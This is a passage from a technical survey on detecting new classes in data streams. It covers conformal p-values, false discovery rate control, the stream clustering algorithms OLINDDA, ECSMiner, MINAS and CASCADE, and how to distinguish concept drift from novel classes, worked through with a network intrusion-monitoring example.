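Conformal p-values turn the held-back scores into a guarantee. Let x₁ to xₙ be calibration samples, meaning known samples that played no part in building the score. The p-value of a new sample x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration samples with s(xᵢ) ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration connections score at least as high as a new connection, its p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.005. A detector that flags every sample with a p-value of at most α has a false alarm rate of at most α.

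The proof resembles the shuffling argument for the Good-Turing estimate. Suppose the new sample belongs to a known class and comes from the same source as the n calibration samples. Then its score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. If n is 999, the chance that it is among the 50 highest is 50/1,000, so flagging p-values up to 0.05 raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The p-values are valid for any score, even random numbers, but a random score also flags only 5% of samples from the new class.

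The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) examines what can happen with a particular set. With 100 calibration samples and a target of 10%, the false alarm rate has a real chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 samples, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%. The spread of the false alarm rate relative to the target is roughly 1/√(nα), where n is the number of calibration samples and α is the target, so low targets need many more samples. The paper also gives adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as at least 90%, instead of only on average. The adjustment makes detection harder because it raises the p-values. With 1,000 calibration samples, for example, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038.

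### Exchangeability and drift

The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration samples and the new sample would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one fixed source are exchangeable, but samples from a drifting stream are not, because the newest differ systematically from the older ones. For example, if the company moves its backups to a new provider and ordinary connections become longer, their scores rise. The monitor then flags far more than 5% of them, because the engineers calibrated the threshold on last month's traffic.

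In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Balachandran (2026) measured false alarm rates in 96 settings with images, texts and documents. Detectors calibrated on training data for a 10% false alarm rate flagged 19.4% of known test samples on average. Calibrating on known samples from the test data brought the rate to 10.0%, but engineers do not have such samples in advance.

*Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) warns that interleaving a dataset's records can mask their dependence on time and make exchangeability look more plausible than it is.

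Xie and colleagues suggest correcting for this by reweighting the calibration set. If long connections are now three times as common as before, each long connection in the set counts three times. Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that this works if the mix of inputs has changed but the meaning of "normal" has not, and if the old data include every kind of input that now occurs. Because the weights have to be estimated, the exact guarantee no longer holds automatically. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) uses weights to derive a false alarm guarantee for data that are not exchangeable, including data that drift over time.

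Another repair is to let the detector update itself from the stream, but this can make detection worse. Balachandran studied detectors that store the most unusual samples they receive and treat later samples close to these as probably new. When no new classes are appearing, the most unusual samples come from known classes. The detector stores them anyway, which raises the scores of similar known-class samples, so it stores more of those too. When new-class samples were few and arrived in bursts, over 90% of the stored samples came from known classes. The AUROC, which is the chance that a random new-class sample scores higher than a random known-class sample, fell by 0.163 on average compared with the same detector left unchanged. Balachandran's solution is to test each candidate against a fixed reserve of known samples before storing it, so that earlier mistakes cannot affect later decisions.

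Balachandran also corrects the threshold without labels, by setting it on the stream itself and allowing for an estimated share of new-class samples. In 1,695 test cases with drift, the false alarm rate averaged 4.2%, below the 10% target. The corrected detector typically caught about two thirds as many new-class samples as one calibrated with the true labels. Balachandran proves that some loss is unavoidable. If new-class samples make up a share π of the stream and look exactly like the most unusual known samples, a method without labels that keeps false alarms at α under drift can catch at most α/(π + α(1 − π)) of them. With π = 5% and α = 10%, the limit is 69%.

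### Why most flags are false

Suppose the monitor's detector has a 5% false alarm rate and catches 90% of the new attack. Each day it then flags 4,995 of the 99,900 known connections and 90 of the 100 attack connections. Under 2% of these 5,085 flags are correct. At five minutes per flag, an analyst would need 424 hours to check one day's flags.

If the new class makes up a share π of the stream, the detector catches a share d of it, and the false alarm rate is f, then the share of correct flags is

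πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the flags to be right, only 90 can be false, so the false alarm rate must fall to 90/99,900, or about 0.09%, 55 times lower than before. This assumes that the detector still catches 90% of the attack, but raising the threshold to cut false alarms also lets more of the attack through. With fewer correct flags, the false alarm rate has to fall even further. In Balachandran's worst case, with drift and no labels, a detector limited to a 0.09% false alarm rate could catch at most 47% of this attack.

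The AUROC does not reflect this, since it does not depend on how rare the new class is. Hendrycks and Gimpel cautioned that the metric is not ideal when one group is much larger than the other.

A very low false alarm rate also needs a lot of calibration data. The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration samples, so no connection can get a p-value as low as 0.09% with fewer than 1,109 samples. With exactly 1,109, the true false alarm rate has about a one in seven chance of being more than double the target. By the formula from Bates and colleagues, reducing the relative spread of the true rate to 10% takes about 111,000 samples, more than a full day of known traffic.

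### Controlling the share of false flags

Analysts care what share of their flags are false, so a detector can directly control the false discovery rate, which is the expected value of that share. If the share π of new-class samples is known, a fixed limit on the p-values is enough. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) gives the limit as πα/(1 + π − α), where α is now the tolerated false discovery rate. With π = 0.001 and α = 0.5, the limit is about 0.1%, slightly above the 0.09% calculated earlier because the formula does not account for missed attacks. But π is rarely known for a new class, and the Good-Turing estimate for the monitor's traffic was zero.

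The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does not need π. It sorts a batch's m p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the k-th value is at most kα/m, and flags the k samples with the lowest values. Suppose that 90 attack connections and 90 ordinary ones have p-values of at most 0.0009. With m = 100,000 and α = 0.5, the limit for k = 180 is 180 × 0.5/100,000 = 0.0009, so the procedure finds the right threshold and flags these 180. Bates and colleagues prove that it remains valid for conformal p-values, even though these depend on the same calibration samples.

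*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) notes that the false discovery rate is only an average, so the actual share of false flags on a given day may be much higher. The guarantee also relies on exchangeability. *Full-conformal novelty detection* (2025) replaces p-values with e-values, which are non-negative numbers that average at most 1 when nothing is new, so a large one is evidence of novelty.

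A sample can also be unusual only in its context. A large transfer at three in the morning is normal for a backup server but not for a receptionist's laptop. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, compare each sample mainly with others from a similar context. This leaves few samples to compare with, so they also use samples from the incoming batch and correct for any new-class samples it may contain. Their proof requires contexts to have the same distribution in the old and new data, although the method tolerated some shifts in their experiments.

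These procedures need a whole batch, but a monitor has to decide about each connection as it arrives. Online rules cap the sum of the limits applied to all p-values so far, and raise the cap as the detector flags more connections. Under the rule called LORD++, the cap is α times the number of flags, or α if there have been none. With α = 0.5, a monitor that flagged 180 connections in a day would have a cap of 90, which allows an average limit of 0.0009 per connection, as before. If it had flagged none, the cap would be 0.5 and the average limit 0.000005, so after a long quiet period the detector can hardly flag anything. Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, designed rules for streams in which anomalies are extremely rare and successive tests depend on one another.

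Conformal p-values fit online rules badly because they all use the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every p-value is too small. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) solves this by adding each sample to the calibration set once someone has confirmed that it is a known one. If the known samples are exchangeable, their p-values are then independent. When feedback confirms that a tested sample was new, the rule also recovers the error allowance it used on that test. The guarantee covers a slightly weaker quantity, the expected number of false flags divided by the expected total number of flags. It also assumes that the true answer arrives immediately for every sample, flagged or not, so the monitor's analysts would have to label all 100,000 connections a day.

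## When do flagged samples amount to a new class?

The monitor's detector flags roughly 5,000 connections each day, but only 90 come from the new attack. Stream methods pick these out by holding flagged samples in a buffer and searching it for cohesive groups. Connections from one attack tend to have many close neighbours in the buffer, while a false alarm usually has few and is eventually removed as noise.

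Searching for a group delays detection, because dozens of attack connections may pass before the group is large enough to notice. Detectors that evaluate each sample alone avoid this delay. Of the methods that Gaudreault classified by whether they use a buffer, roughly three in five do.

### Micro-clusters

To save memory, many methods store only summaries of groups of samples, known as micro-clusters. CluStream, a clustering algorithm from 2003, stores the number of samples in each group and the sums of their values, squared values, arrival times and squared arrival times.

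Suppose a micro-cluster has three samples with the values 2, 4 and 6, which arrived at seconds 10, 20 and 30. Its five totals are the number of samples (3), the sum of their values (12), the sum of the squared values (56), the sum of the arrival times (60) and the sum of the squared times (1,400). The centroid, or centre, is 12/3 = 4, and the standard deviation is √(56/3 − 4²) = 1.63. When a sample with the value 8 arrives at second 40, the totals become 4, 20, 120, 100 and 3,000. The system can then calculate the new centroid, 5, and the new standard deviation, 2.24, without the original samples. To merge two micro-clusters, it adds their totals. The time totals show how recently a micro-cluster was active.

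With d features, a micro-cluster takes 2d + 3 numbers. If the monitor describes each connection by four features, a micro-cluster takes 11 numbers, whether the group has 40 members or 40,000. This saves space but loses the group's shape, because two separate clumps and one broad cloud can have the same totals.

### OLINDDA

OLINDDA (2007) treats all known data as a single "normal" class. It groups the training samples with k-means, which assigns each sample to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. A new sample that falls too far from these groups goes into the buffer. OLINDDA then runs k-means on the buffer and tests each resulting cluster.

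Spinosa, de Carvalho and Gama (2009) require a valid cluster to be cohesive and representative (having enough members). Their algorithm, OLINDDA, tests cohesion by comparing how tightly the candidate and the known clusters are packed. If known samples lie 1 unit from their centroids on average, a candidate with a mean distance of 0.8 passes and one with a mean distance of 4 fails.

Gaudreault's thesis reverses this test. It describes a candidate cluster as valid when its mean distance is higher than the known average, on the grounds that the cluster is then far enough from known concepts. But this distance measures how spread out a cluster is, not how far it lies from anything else, so the reversed test would accept scattered noise and reject forty nearly identical connections. *Classification and Novel Class Detection in Concept-Drifting Data Streams under Time Constraints* (Masud, Gao and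 colleagues, 2009) uses OLINDDA as a baseline and describes it as requiring a new class to be at least as dense as the normal one, which fits the requirement of cohesion.

They also criticise the requirement because real classes differ in density. OLINDDA would never recognise a new class whose samples vary more than normal ones, however many arrived. But it needs no true labels during the stream, only examples of normal data at the start.

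### ECSMiner

Masud and colleagues' algorithm, ECSMiner, handles several known classes. It cuts the stream into chunks of 2,000 samples, trains a classifier on each chunk and keeps the best six. It also clusters each classifier's training samples and stores each cluster as a sphere, centred on the centroid and reaching to the farthest member. If a new sample falls inside any of these spheres, the classifiers immediately vote on which known label to give it. Otherwise, it goes into the buffer. This filter removes many false alarms, but a single outlier in the training data can enlarge a sphere enough to cover part of a new class.

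ECSMiner judges the buffered samples with the q-neighbourhood silhouette coefficient:

q-NSC(x) = (D_known − D_out) / max(D_known, D_out)

D_out is the mean distance from x to its q nearest neighbours among the other flagged samples. D_known is the smallest mean distance from x to its q nearest neighbours in any one known class. Suppose a flagged connection lies on average 6 units from its neighbours in "normal", 9 from those in "port scan" and 14 from those in "password guessing", so D_known is 6. If its flagged neighbours are 2 units away on average, the coefficient is (6 − 2)/6 = 0.67, which suggests a new group. If instead its neighbours in "normal" are 2 units away and its flagged neighbours 6, the coefficient is (2 − 6)/6 = −0.67, and the connection probably belongs to normal traffic.

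The coefficient lies between −1 and 1. Because it is a ratio, distances of 60 and 20 also give 0.67, so it shows which neighbours are closer but not how far away they are.

Comparing all pairs of flagged samples is slow, so ECSMiner first groups the buffer with k-means and computes an approximate coefficient for each cluster. Masud and colleagues calculate that this changes the result by at most 1/30 when the coefficient is 0.9 or more, as they found it usually is for new classes. Each of the six classifiers counts the samples in clusters with a positive coefficient and votes for a new class if the total exceeds q, which is 50 by default. ECSMiner declares a new class only if all six agree.

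The grouping test uses no labels, but the rest of ECSMiner depends on them. Masud and colleagues assume that the true label of every sample arrives after a fixed delay, which was 1,000 samples in their main comparison. ECSMiner uses the labels to train its next classifier and to remove known samples from the buffer. Delayed labels are plausible for credit cards, since customers eventually report fraud. For the network monitor, a delay of 1,000 connections is only about 14 minutes, far too short for its analysts to label them all.

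### MINAS

MINAS needs no true labels during the stream, although in one variant an expert labels a few samples. It uses labelled training data to build a separate set of micro-clusters for each known class, often about 100 per class. If "normal" traffic consists of short web requests and long backups, both groups get micro-clusters, and the gap between them, where an attack may fall, has none.

MINAS gives a new sample the label of its nearest micro-cluster if the sample lies within that micro-cluster's radius, and otherwise stores it in the buffer. The radius is a multiple of the standard deviation, so a stray sample affects it less than the radius of ECSMiner's spheres. In a cluster with 99 members at a distance of 1 from the centre and one at 10, ECSMiner's radius would be 10, while the standard deviation is about 1.4.

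Once the buffer holds enough samples, MINAS clusters them and computes a simplified silhouette for each cluster:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where b is the distance from the cluster's centroid to the nearest known centroid and a is the spread of the cluster's members around their own centroid. A cluster is valid if this value is positive and the cluster has a minimum number of members. For forty attack connections with a spread of 1 at a distance of 30, the silhouette is 29/30 = 0.97. If a cluster fails, its members stay in the buffer for later attempts until they become too old.

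This is almost the same calculation as ECSMiner's approximate coefficient, but MINAS applies the size limit to each cluster separately. ECSMiner adds clusters together, so three unrelated groups of 20 flagged samples can pass its limit of 50 and appear as one new class. MINAS uses a separate rule to decide whether a valid cluster is a new class or a known class that has moved.

### CASCADE

Gaudreault's CASCADE (2026) also works without true labels during the stream. For each known class, it trains a binary classifier, with its own threshold, to estimate the probability that a sample belongs to that class rather than to any other. Suppose the "normal" classifier gives a connection a probability of 0.70 against a threshold of 0.90, and the other two classifiers give it 0.10 and 0.05. All three probabilities are below their thresholds, so the connection goes into the buffer. Unlike softmax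 probabilities, these do not have to add up to 1, so all of them can be low.

One way to set the thresholds is to maximise a weighted version of the Youden index:

J = TPR + w(1 − FPR)

Each threshold is scored by TPR + w(1 − FPR), where TPR is the share of a class's own training samples that its classifier accepts, FPR is the share of other classes' samples that it accepts by mistake, and w is a weight. Suppose a threshold of 0.5 gives a TPR of 0.98 and an FPR of 0.05, while a threshold of 0.9 gives 0.90 and 0.01. With w = 1, the lower threshold scores 1.93 and the higher one 1.89. With w = 3, the lower threshold scores 3.83 and the higher one 3.87. The higher threshold makes it harder for a new attack to pass as a known class, but it also rejects a tenth of the class's own samples, and most of these end up in the buffer.

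For each sample in the buffer, CASCADE computes three kinds of meta-features: the probabilities from the binary classifiers, the distances to the centroids of the known classes, and a compressed version of the original features from principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the training data vary most. It then groups the samples on these meta-features with agglomerative hierarchical clustering, which starts with each sample on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest groups. CASCADE treats each resulting cluster with at least a minimum number of members as a new group.

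CASCADE does not test the clusters it forms for cohesion or separation. If the buffer holds 1,000 false alarms and the clustering divides them into ten groups, at least one group must have 100 or more members. With a minimum cluster size of 30, CASCADE would then report a new class made of ordinary traffic. The method therefore relies heavily on its thresholds to keep known samples out of the buffer.

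### The same groups under each test

Suppose known samples lie 1 unit from their centroids on average, and every algorithm requires a group to have more than 30 samples. The table shows the result each test would give for three candidate groups, assuming the clustering step has kept each group whole.

| Candidate group | OLINDDA | ECSMiner and MINAS | CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 similar attack connections, 0.8 units from their centroid on average and 30 from the nearest known cluster | Valid | Valid (0.97) | Valid |
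| 60 connections from a more varied attack, 4 units from their centroid and 30 from the nearest known cluster | Invalid | Valid (0.87) | Valid |
| 60 false alarms at the edge of normal traffic, 4 units from their centroid and 3 from the nearest known cluster | Invalid | Invalid (−0.25) | Valid |

The silhouette gives the right answer in all three cases because it compares a group's spread with its distance from known data, not with the spread of other classes. It can still fail on noise that is far from everything. Sixty corrupted records with a spread of 10 and a distance of 30 from known data would score 0.67, although corruption is all they have in common.

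All these tests also assume that samples of one class lie closer to each other than to other classes. Gao, Wang and Chandra (2018) point out in *Adaptive Image Stream Classification via Convolutional Neural Network with Intrinsic Similarity Metrics* that this often fails for raw images. A handwritten 1 can look more like a 7 than like another 1, so a detector that knows only the 1s may never put the 7s into its buffer. They train a neural network to move images of the same class together and images of different classes apart. Training aims to place each image at least e ≈ 2.7 times as far from an image of another class as from one of its own, after adding 1 to both distances. The network learns only from known classes, so it may still place a new class among them.

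### Group size, neighbours and buffer age

The user has to choose the minimum group size, q. A smaller q finds new classes sooner but lets more chance groups through. Masud and colleagues found that ECSMiner worked best with q between 20 and 100, and that it missed new classes when q was very large. But new classes were common in one of their streams, making up more than 12% of the first 100,000 samples. ECSMiner discards a buffered sample after 2,000 more have arrived, and 2,000 arrivals in that stream contain about 240 new-class samples. In the monitor's traffic, where the attack makes up one connection in 1,000, 2,000 arrivals contain about two, which is too few to form a group of even 20.

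The monitor can also miss a faster attack. It handles 2,000 connections in about 29 minutes, so if an attacker makes forty connections in an hour, the buffer holds about 19 of them at a time, too few to meet a minimum of either 50 or 20. With a minimum of 10, the monitor would detect the attack in about a quarter of an hour, but it would also treat eleven retries of the same failed download as a new class.

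The number of neighbours affects how much a small group stands out. Suppose forty attack connections lie 1 unit apart in the buffer, and both the false alarms and the nearest known samples lie 30 units from them. With 20 neighbours, D_out is 1 and the coefficient is 0.97. With 50, only 39 of each attack connection's neighbours are other attack connections, and the remaining 11 are false alarms. D_out rises to (39 × 1 + 11 × 30)/50 = 7.4, and the coefficient falls to 0.75. With two neighbours, any three similar false alarms get a high coefficient. ECSMiner uses the same q for the number of neighbours and the minimum group size, so the user can't set them separately.

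To collect more than 50 connections from the monitor's attack, ECSMiner's buffer would have to keep samples for about 51,000 arrivals, or 12 hours. With a false alarm rate of 5%, it would also collect about 2,550 ordinary connections. Some of these would form groups that look like new classes. A kind of ordinary connection that occurs once in 2,000 appears about once in a training chunk, and ECSMiner drops any training cluster with fewer than three members as noise. A 12-hour buffer would hold about 25 of these connections, which lie close to each other and far from anything in the stored training data.

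A limit on the number of samples causes similar problems. Masud and colleagues gave OLINDDA a buffer of 200 samples. The monitor would fill it in less than an hour, and three or four of those samples would be attack connections.

ECSMiner must also label each sample within a deadline, which was 400 arrivals in the main comparison. If no new class has emerged by then, a flagged sample gets the label of a known class. Masud and colleagues found that ECSMiner missed fewer new-class samples with a longer deadline. It missed more when they used more than six classifiers, because all of them must agree before a sample is flagged.

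Engineers can hide known classes to choose these settings as well as to estimate the miss rate. Gaudreault kept 55% of the known classes, rounding up, and hid the rest. For the monitor, engineers would hide one of its three classes at a time and keep the settings that work best over the three rounds. Gaudreault tested four combinations of settings for CASCADE, nine for ECSMiner and 72 for MINAS. But a hidden class such as port scans may have thousands of samples, so this tuning can favour a minimum group size that a rare attack never reaches.

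### Why one class becomes several groups

A stream method that finds a new attack may report it as three or four new classes. One reason is that k-means returns as many clusters as the user requests. ECSMiner by default requests one for every 40 flagged samples in the buffer, so if 200 connections from a single attack fill the buffer, k-means still divides them into five clusters. ECSMiner labels all five "novel", so it doesn't report extra classes, but it can't distinguish two new attacks that arrive together until the true labels come in.

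A class can also be split when it changes over time. Suppose MINAS accepts a group of forty attack connections that each send about 5 kilobytes. If the attacker then starts sending 8 kilobytes, the new connections may fall outside the first group's radius, enter the buffer and form a second group. Whether the second group gets a new label depends on its distance from the first. A class that disappears and later returns can recover its old label, because MINAS moves micro-clusters that have attracted no recent samples into a "sleep memory" and compares new groups with them.

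In other cases the split reflects a real difference. An attack may come in two versions, or an analyst may use one name for connections that have little in common in the measured features. No clustering rule can determine that the analyst wants a single class.

In OLINDDA, described in *Cluster-based novel concept detection in data streams applied to intrusion detection* (2008), a new concept starts as a single cohesive cluster and later becomes a set of clusters. Its developers expected one class to be split into several concepts, so OLINDDA merges concepts that are similar. Too much merging can join two different attacks, while too little leaves analysts with duplicates.

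Splitting also makes the results hard to judge. Spinosa and colleagues report that their groups were pure, meaning that each contained mostly samples from one real class. But purity does not penalise splitting, so a method that put every flagged sample in its own group would be perfectly pure. *Evaluation of Multiclass Novelty Detection Algorithms for Data Streams* therefore matches the groups to the true classes before counting errors, and allows several groups to belong to one class.

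## Why does a new class look like covariate drift until the classifier is updated?

A cohesive group in the buffer may be a known class that has drifted rather than a new class. Suppose again that the company moves its backups to a new provider and those connections become much longer. Like the forty attack connections, they form a tight group far from the stored traffic and pass the silhouette test. But the backups are still normal traffic, so the monitor should keep labelling them "normal", while the attack needs a new label.

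The moved backups are a case of covariate drift, in which the inputs change while the rule linking input to label stays the same. A new class changes the rule too, because some inputs now have a label that no input had before. But the classifier does not have that label, and usually nobody has labelled any samples with it yet, so only the change in the inputs can be measured.

### The same inputs from two causes

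Let P(x) be the distribution of inputs before the new class arrives, Q(x) the distribution of the new class's inputs, and a the new class's share of the stream. Once it has arrived, the inputs follow

P′(x) = (1 − a)P(x) + aQ(x)

Suppose the monitor records only whether a connection is short or long. Ordinary traffic is 80% short and 20% long. If a new attack uses only long connections and makes up 10% of the stream, the share of long connections rises to 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%.

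Now suppose there is no attack, but staff send more large files, until 28% of connections are long. The correct label for every connection is still "normal", so this is pure covariate drift, and it produces the same inputs as the attack.

The same construction works for any P, Q and a. The known classes alone produce P′(x), and the old label rule holds wherever the training data determine it. Samples that Q places in a region the training data never reached can take any known label, since nothing in the training data contradicts it. A detector that receives only inputs then behaves identically in the two streams, so if it reports a new class 90% of the time when there is one, it also does so 90% of the time when there is none. Collecting more unlabelled data does not help.

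Practical methods distinguish new classes from drift by assuming that known classes drift in a certain way, for example gradually. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but the unlabelled stream cannot confirm them.

Mistaking a new class for drift can also hide it from the detector. If the extra long connections in the stream above are an attack, reweighting the calibration samples to match the stream makes those connections count as ordinary, and the detector flags no more of the stream than its false alarm rate allows.

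### What researchers count as drift

Stream researchers use "concept drift" for any change in the distribution of the data, so Komorniczak treats the arrival of a new class as a special case of it. Image researchers call the arrival of new classes "semantic shift" and reserve "covariate shift" for changes that leave the labels intact. Li and colleagues give the examples of going from handwritten to typed characters, or from natural images to cartoons.

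*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a test set that shares no labels with the training set. This definition suits an image benchmark, but in a stream, most samples usually still belong to known classes after a new one arrives.

Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, distinguish "virtual drift", in which only P(x) changes, from "real drift", in which the label rule P(y|x) changes. They classify new classes as real drift. However, their formal definition of real drift also requires P(x) to stay the same, and a new class usually changes it. For example, an attack that appears in a region with no earlier data changes both P(x) and P(y|x).

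Whether an input counts as a new class or as covariate drift also depends on how people name the classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the first label means "dog", but is a drifted example of a known class if the label means "animal". The trained network could be the same in both cases.

### Detectors that monitor errors

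*On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) divides drift detectors into those that need labels and those that do not. Detectors that need labels track how often the classifier is wrong.

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), from 2004, is a well-known example. After i labelled samples with an error rate of p, it computes the standard deviation s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p + s was lowest. It then gives a warning when

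p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

and signals drift when the sum reaches p_min + 3·s_min.

Suppose analysts have labelled 10,000 connections and the monitor got 5% of them wrong. Then s is 0.22 percentage points, and the limit for signalling drift is 5% + 3s = 5.65%.

ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window of recent results instead of the whole history. The window grows while the error rate is stable. If two sufficiently long parts of it have clearly different averages, ADWIN signals drift and shortens the window. A statistical bound sets how large the difference must be, so the user does not have to choose a window length.

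### Do error monitors miss a new class?

Komorniczak writes that methods monitoring classifier errors will not recognise a new class until someone adapts the classifier. Whether this is true depends on the labels.

A new class looks like covariate drift if its samples never receive labels, because the error rate then covers only the known classes. For example, if a classifier has a 5% error rate on the known classes, its measured error stays at 5% however many attacks from the new class it misses. *Synthetic Non-stationary Data Streams for Recognition of the Unknown* (Komorniczak, 2025) illustrates this with a stream in which only known classes receive labels. ADWIN detected drifts in the known classes but could not detect the new classes, while a detector that monitors inputs could.

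Late labels have the same effect for as long as the delay lasts. If customers report card fraud after 30 days, an error monitor misses a new type of fraud for at least 30 days. Wrong labels can be worse, because if an analyst labels a new attack "normal" and the classifier does too, each missed attack counts as a correct answer.

The claim is false when labels are prompt and correct. The classifier gets every sample of the new class wrong, so if the class makes up 10% of fresh samples, the error rate on them rises from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. In the DDM example, the running average would cross the drift limit after about 480 more samples, without any update to the classifier.

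But in the monitor's traffic, where the attack makes up only 0.1%, the error rate rises to only about 5.1%. Suppose DDM has seen a full day of labelled traffic (100,000 connections) before the attack starts. Its warning limit is then about 5.14%, but the average value of p + s would never exceed 5.11%, so DDM would probably not even give a warning.

ADWIN has the same difficulty. The number of labels it needs to detect a change grows with the inverse square of the change's size, and this rise is 100 times smaller than the one at a 10% share. If the larger rise takes 500 labelled samples to detect, the smaller one takes about five million, or 50 days of the monitor's traffic with every connection labelled.

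When labels arrive promptly, the error rate is also unnecessary for detecting a new class, because the first sample that an analyst labels "new attack" proves the class exists without any statistical test.

Few streams have such labels. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate that labelling 0.5% of the 500 million messages then posted on Twitter each day, in order to detect hate speech, would take 350 workers and cost $50,000 a day. Komorniczak's claim is therefore a fair description of most real streams, although the reason is the missing labels and not error monitoring itself.

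### Detectors that monitor inputs

Detectors that work without labels compare recent inputs with older ones. One common tool is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes a single number per sample and finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two sets. For two sets of n samples each, a gap above about 1.36 × √(2/n) is significant at the 5% level.

This test needs no labels, but it needs many samples to detect a small new class. Because P′ − P = a(Q − P), the gap between P′ and P can never be larger than a, the new class's share of the data, even if that class resembles nothing known. Detecting a class with a 10% share takes at least about 370 samples in each set. For a class with a 0.1% share, it takes about 3.7 million, or 37 days of the monitor's traffic.

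Input monitors also raise alarms for harmless changes. Sethi and Kantardzic show that the same shift in the data can leave one classifier's accuracy unchanged and ruin another's, because the two rely on different features. A detector that ignores the classifier cannot tell these cases apart. The detector they propose, MD3, counts only samples in the region where the classifier is uncertain. This reduces false alarms, but MD3 does not count samples of a new class that fall deep inside a known class's region.

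Sethi and Kantardzic list OLINDDA, MINAS and ECSMiner as unsupervised drift detectors, although their developers built them to find new classes. Grouping them this way is reasonable because all three detect samples that do not fit the old data.

Komorniczak tested whether a drift detector's sensitivity setting could separate new classes from drift. If new classes cause smaller changes than drift does, a detector should signal only drift at low sensitivity and both at high sensitivity. Each stream had two known classes, two drifts and three new classes, and arrived in 300 chunks of 500 samples. Komorniczak ran four unsupervised detectors at ten sensitivity settings each.

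When new classes made up 10% of a chunk, most detectors missed them even at high sensitivity. Only the Centroid Distance Drift Detector (CDDD) signalled the first new class, and it missed the second and third. At a 50% share, all four detectors responded to both drifts and new classes. Some settings picked out drift alone, but no pair of settings worked for every detector and type of stream. Engineers would have to calibrate them for their own stream, which requires examples of new classes.

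### OWADD

Komorniczak's later detector, OWADD (Open World Autoencoding Drift Detector), uses two copies of one autoencoder to signal drift and to mark individual samples as known or unknown.

OWADD trains the autoencoder on the first chunk of the stream and then copies it. The first copy handles drift. This copy rebuilds the samples in each chunk, and OWADD records the errors. OWADD draws 30 of these errors at random, draws 30 more from a buffer of 1,000 earlier errors, and uses a t-test to check whether the new ones are larger on average. It repeats this 15 times and signals drift if more than 30% of the tests (at least five) find a significant increase. After each signal, it retrains the first copy on the current chunk and empties the buffer.

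The second copy handles new classes. OWADD estimates how common each size of error was at the start of the stream and marks a sample as unknown if its error is a size that was rare then. It retrains this copy only when someone confirms that a new class has appeared.

A single autoencoder could not do both jobs. If a new attack triggered a drift signal, OWADD would retrain the autoencoder on a chunk containing the attack. The autoencoder would then learn to rebuild attack connections, and OWADD would treat them as known. Keeping the second copy fixed prevents this.

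However, after the company moves its backups, the first copy adapts, but the fixed second copy still rebuilds them badly and OWADD keeps marking them as unknown. OWADD's drift signal also does not identify the cause of a change, so somebody has to investigate before confirming a new class.

Komorniczak evaluated OWADD on 1,950 synthetic streams, 1,800 for drift detection and 150 for recognising new-class samples. Each stream had 50 features and 40,000 samples, which arrived in chunks of 200. The drift-detection streams contained up to four drifts and three to seven new classes, with shares of 5% to 30%. Komorniczak compared OWADD with six other unsupervised detectors and counted a new class as a drift that the detectors should signal.

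Drifts were easier to detect than new classes, and new classes were easier to detect when their share was larger. This is at least partly because a drift in Komorniczak's generator moves all the known classes at once, whereas a new class replaces at most 30% of the samples. A drift that affected only backups might have been just as hard to detect as a new class.

The scoring used two distances. D1 is the average distance from each signal to the nearest real change, and D2 is the average distance from each real change to the nearest signal. If changes occur at chunks 50, 100 and 150 and a detector signals only at chunk 50, D1 is a perfect 0, but D2 is (0 + 50 + 100)/3 = 50.

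CDDD came close to this pattern, with the best D1 of all the detectors but a poor D2 because it largely missed the new classes. On one type of stream with seven new classes, its D1 was 1.6 chunks and its D2 was 15.3, while OWADD scored 2.9 and 6.1. Across all the streams, OWADD ranked second on D1 and third on D2. Komorniczak tuned every method beforehand on the same kind of stream, so they may all do worse on unfamiliar data.

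*How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality* (2026) reports that drift detection experiments almost always use synthetic streams, because researchers need to know exactly when each change happened. It warns that these streams may not represent real data reliably. The drifts and new classes in Komorniczak's experiments also arrive suddenly, which makes them easier to find than gradual ones.

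### Rules for telling drift from a new class

Some novelty detectors try to identify what a group of flagged samples represents. Gaudreault describes two, OLINDDA and MINAS, whose rules both rely on distance.

OLINDDA computes one centre for all its known clusters and the distance from that centre to the farthest cluster. It treats a new group within that distance of the centre as drift and a group beyond it as a new class. MINAS measures the distance from the new group to the nearest known micro-cluster and, if that distance is within a set threshold, treats the group as drift of that micro-cluster's class. ECSMiner has no such rule and treats both drifted groups and new classes as new until their true labels arrive.

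Suppose connection length is the only feature. Web requests are centred at 10 and backups at 70, so the overall centre is 40 and OLINDDA's limit is 30. MINAS's threshold is 10. The table assumes that every group has passed the tests for a valid cluster.

| Group | True cause | OLINDDA | MINAS | ECSMiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack at 100 | New class | New class | New class | New class |
| Attack at 40 | New class | Drift | New class | New class |
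| Attack at 62 | New class | Drift | Drift | New class |
| Backups move to 75 | Drift | New class | Drift | New class |
| Backups move to 90 | Drift | New class | New class | New class |

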